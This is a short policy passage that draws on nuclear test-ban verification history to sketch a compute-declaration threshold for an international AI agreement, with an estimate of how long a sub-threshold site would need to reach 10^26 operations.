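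Nuclear negotiators had to match their bans to what they could check. In 1963 they banned tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, but that treaty came into force only in 1990, after they agreed on better ways to measure explosions. An AI agreement built the same way might start by requiring states to declare every site with more than 10,000 advanced chips, since intelligence services could probably find any undeclared site of that size. On the draft's assumptions, a site just under the limit would still need about four months to reach 10^26 operations.
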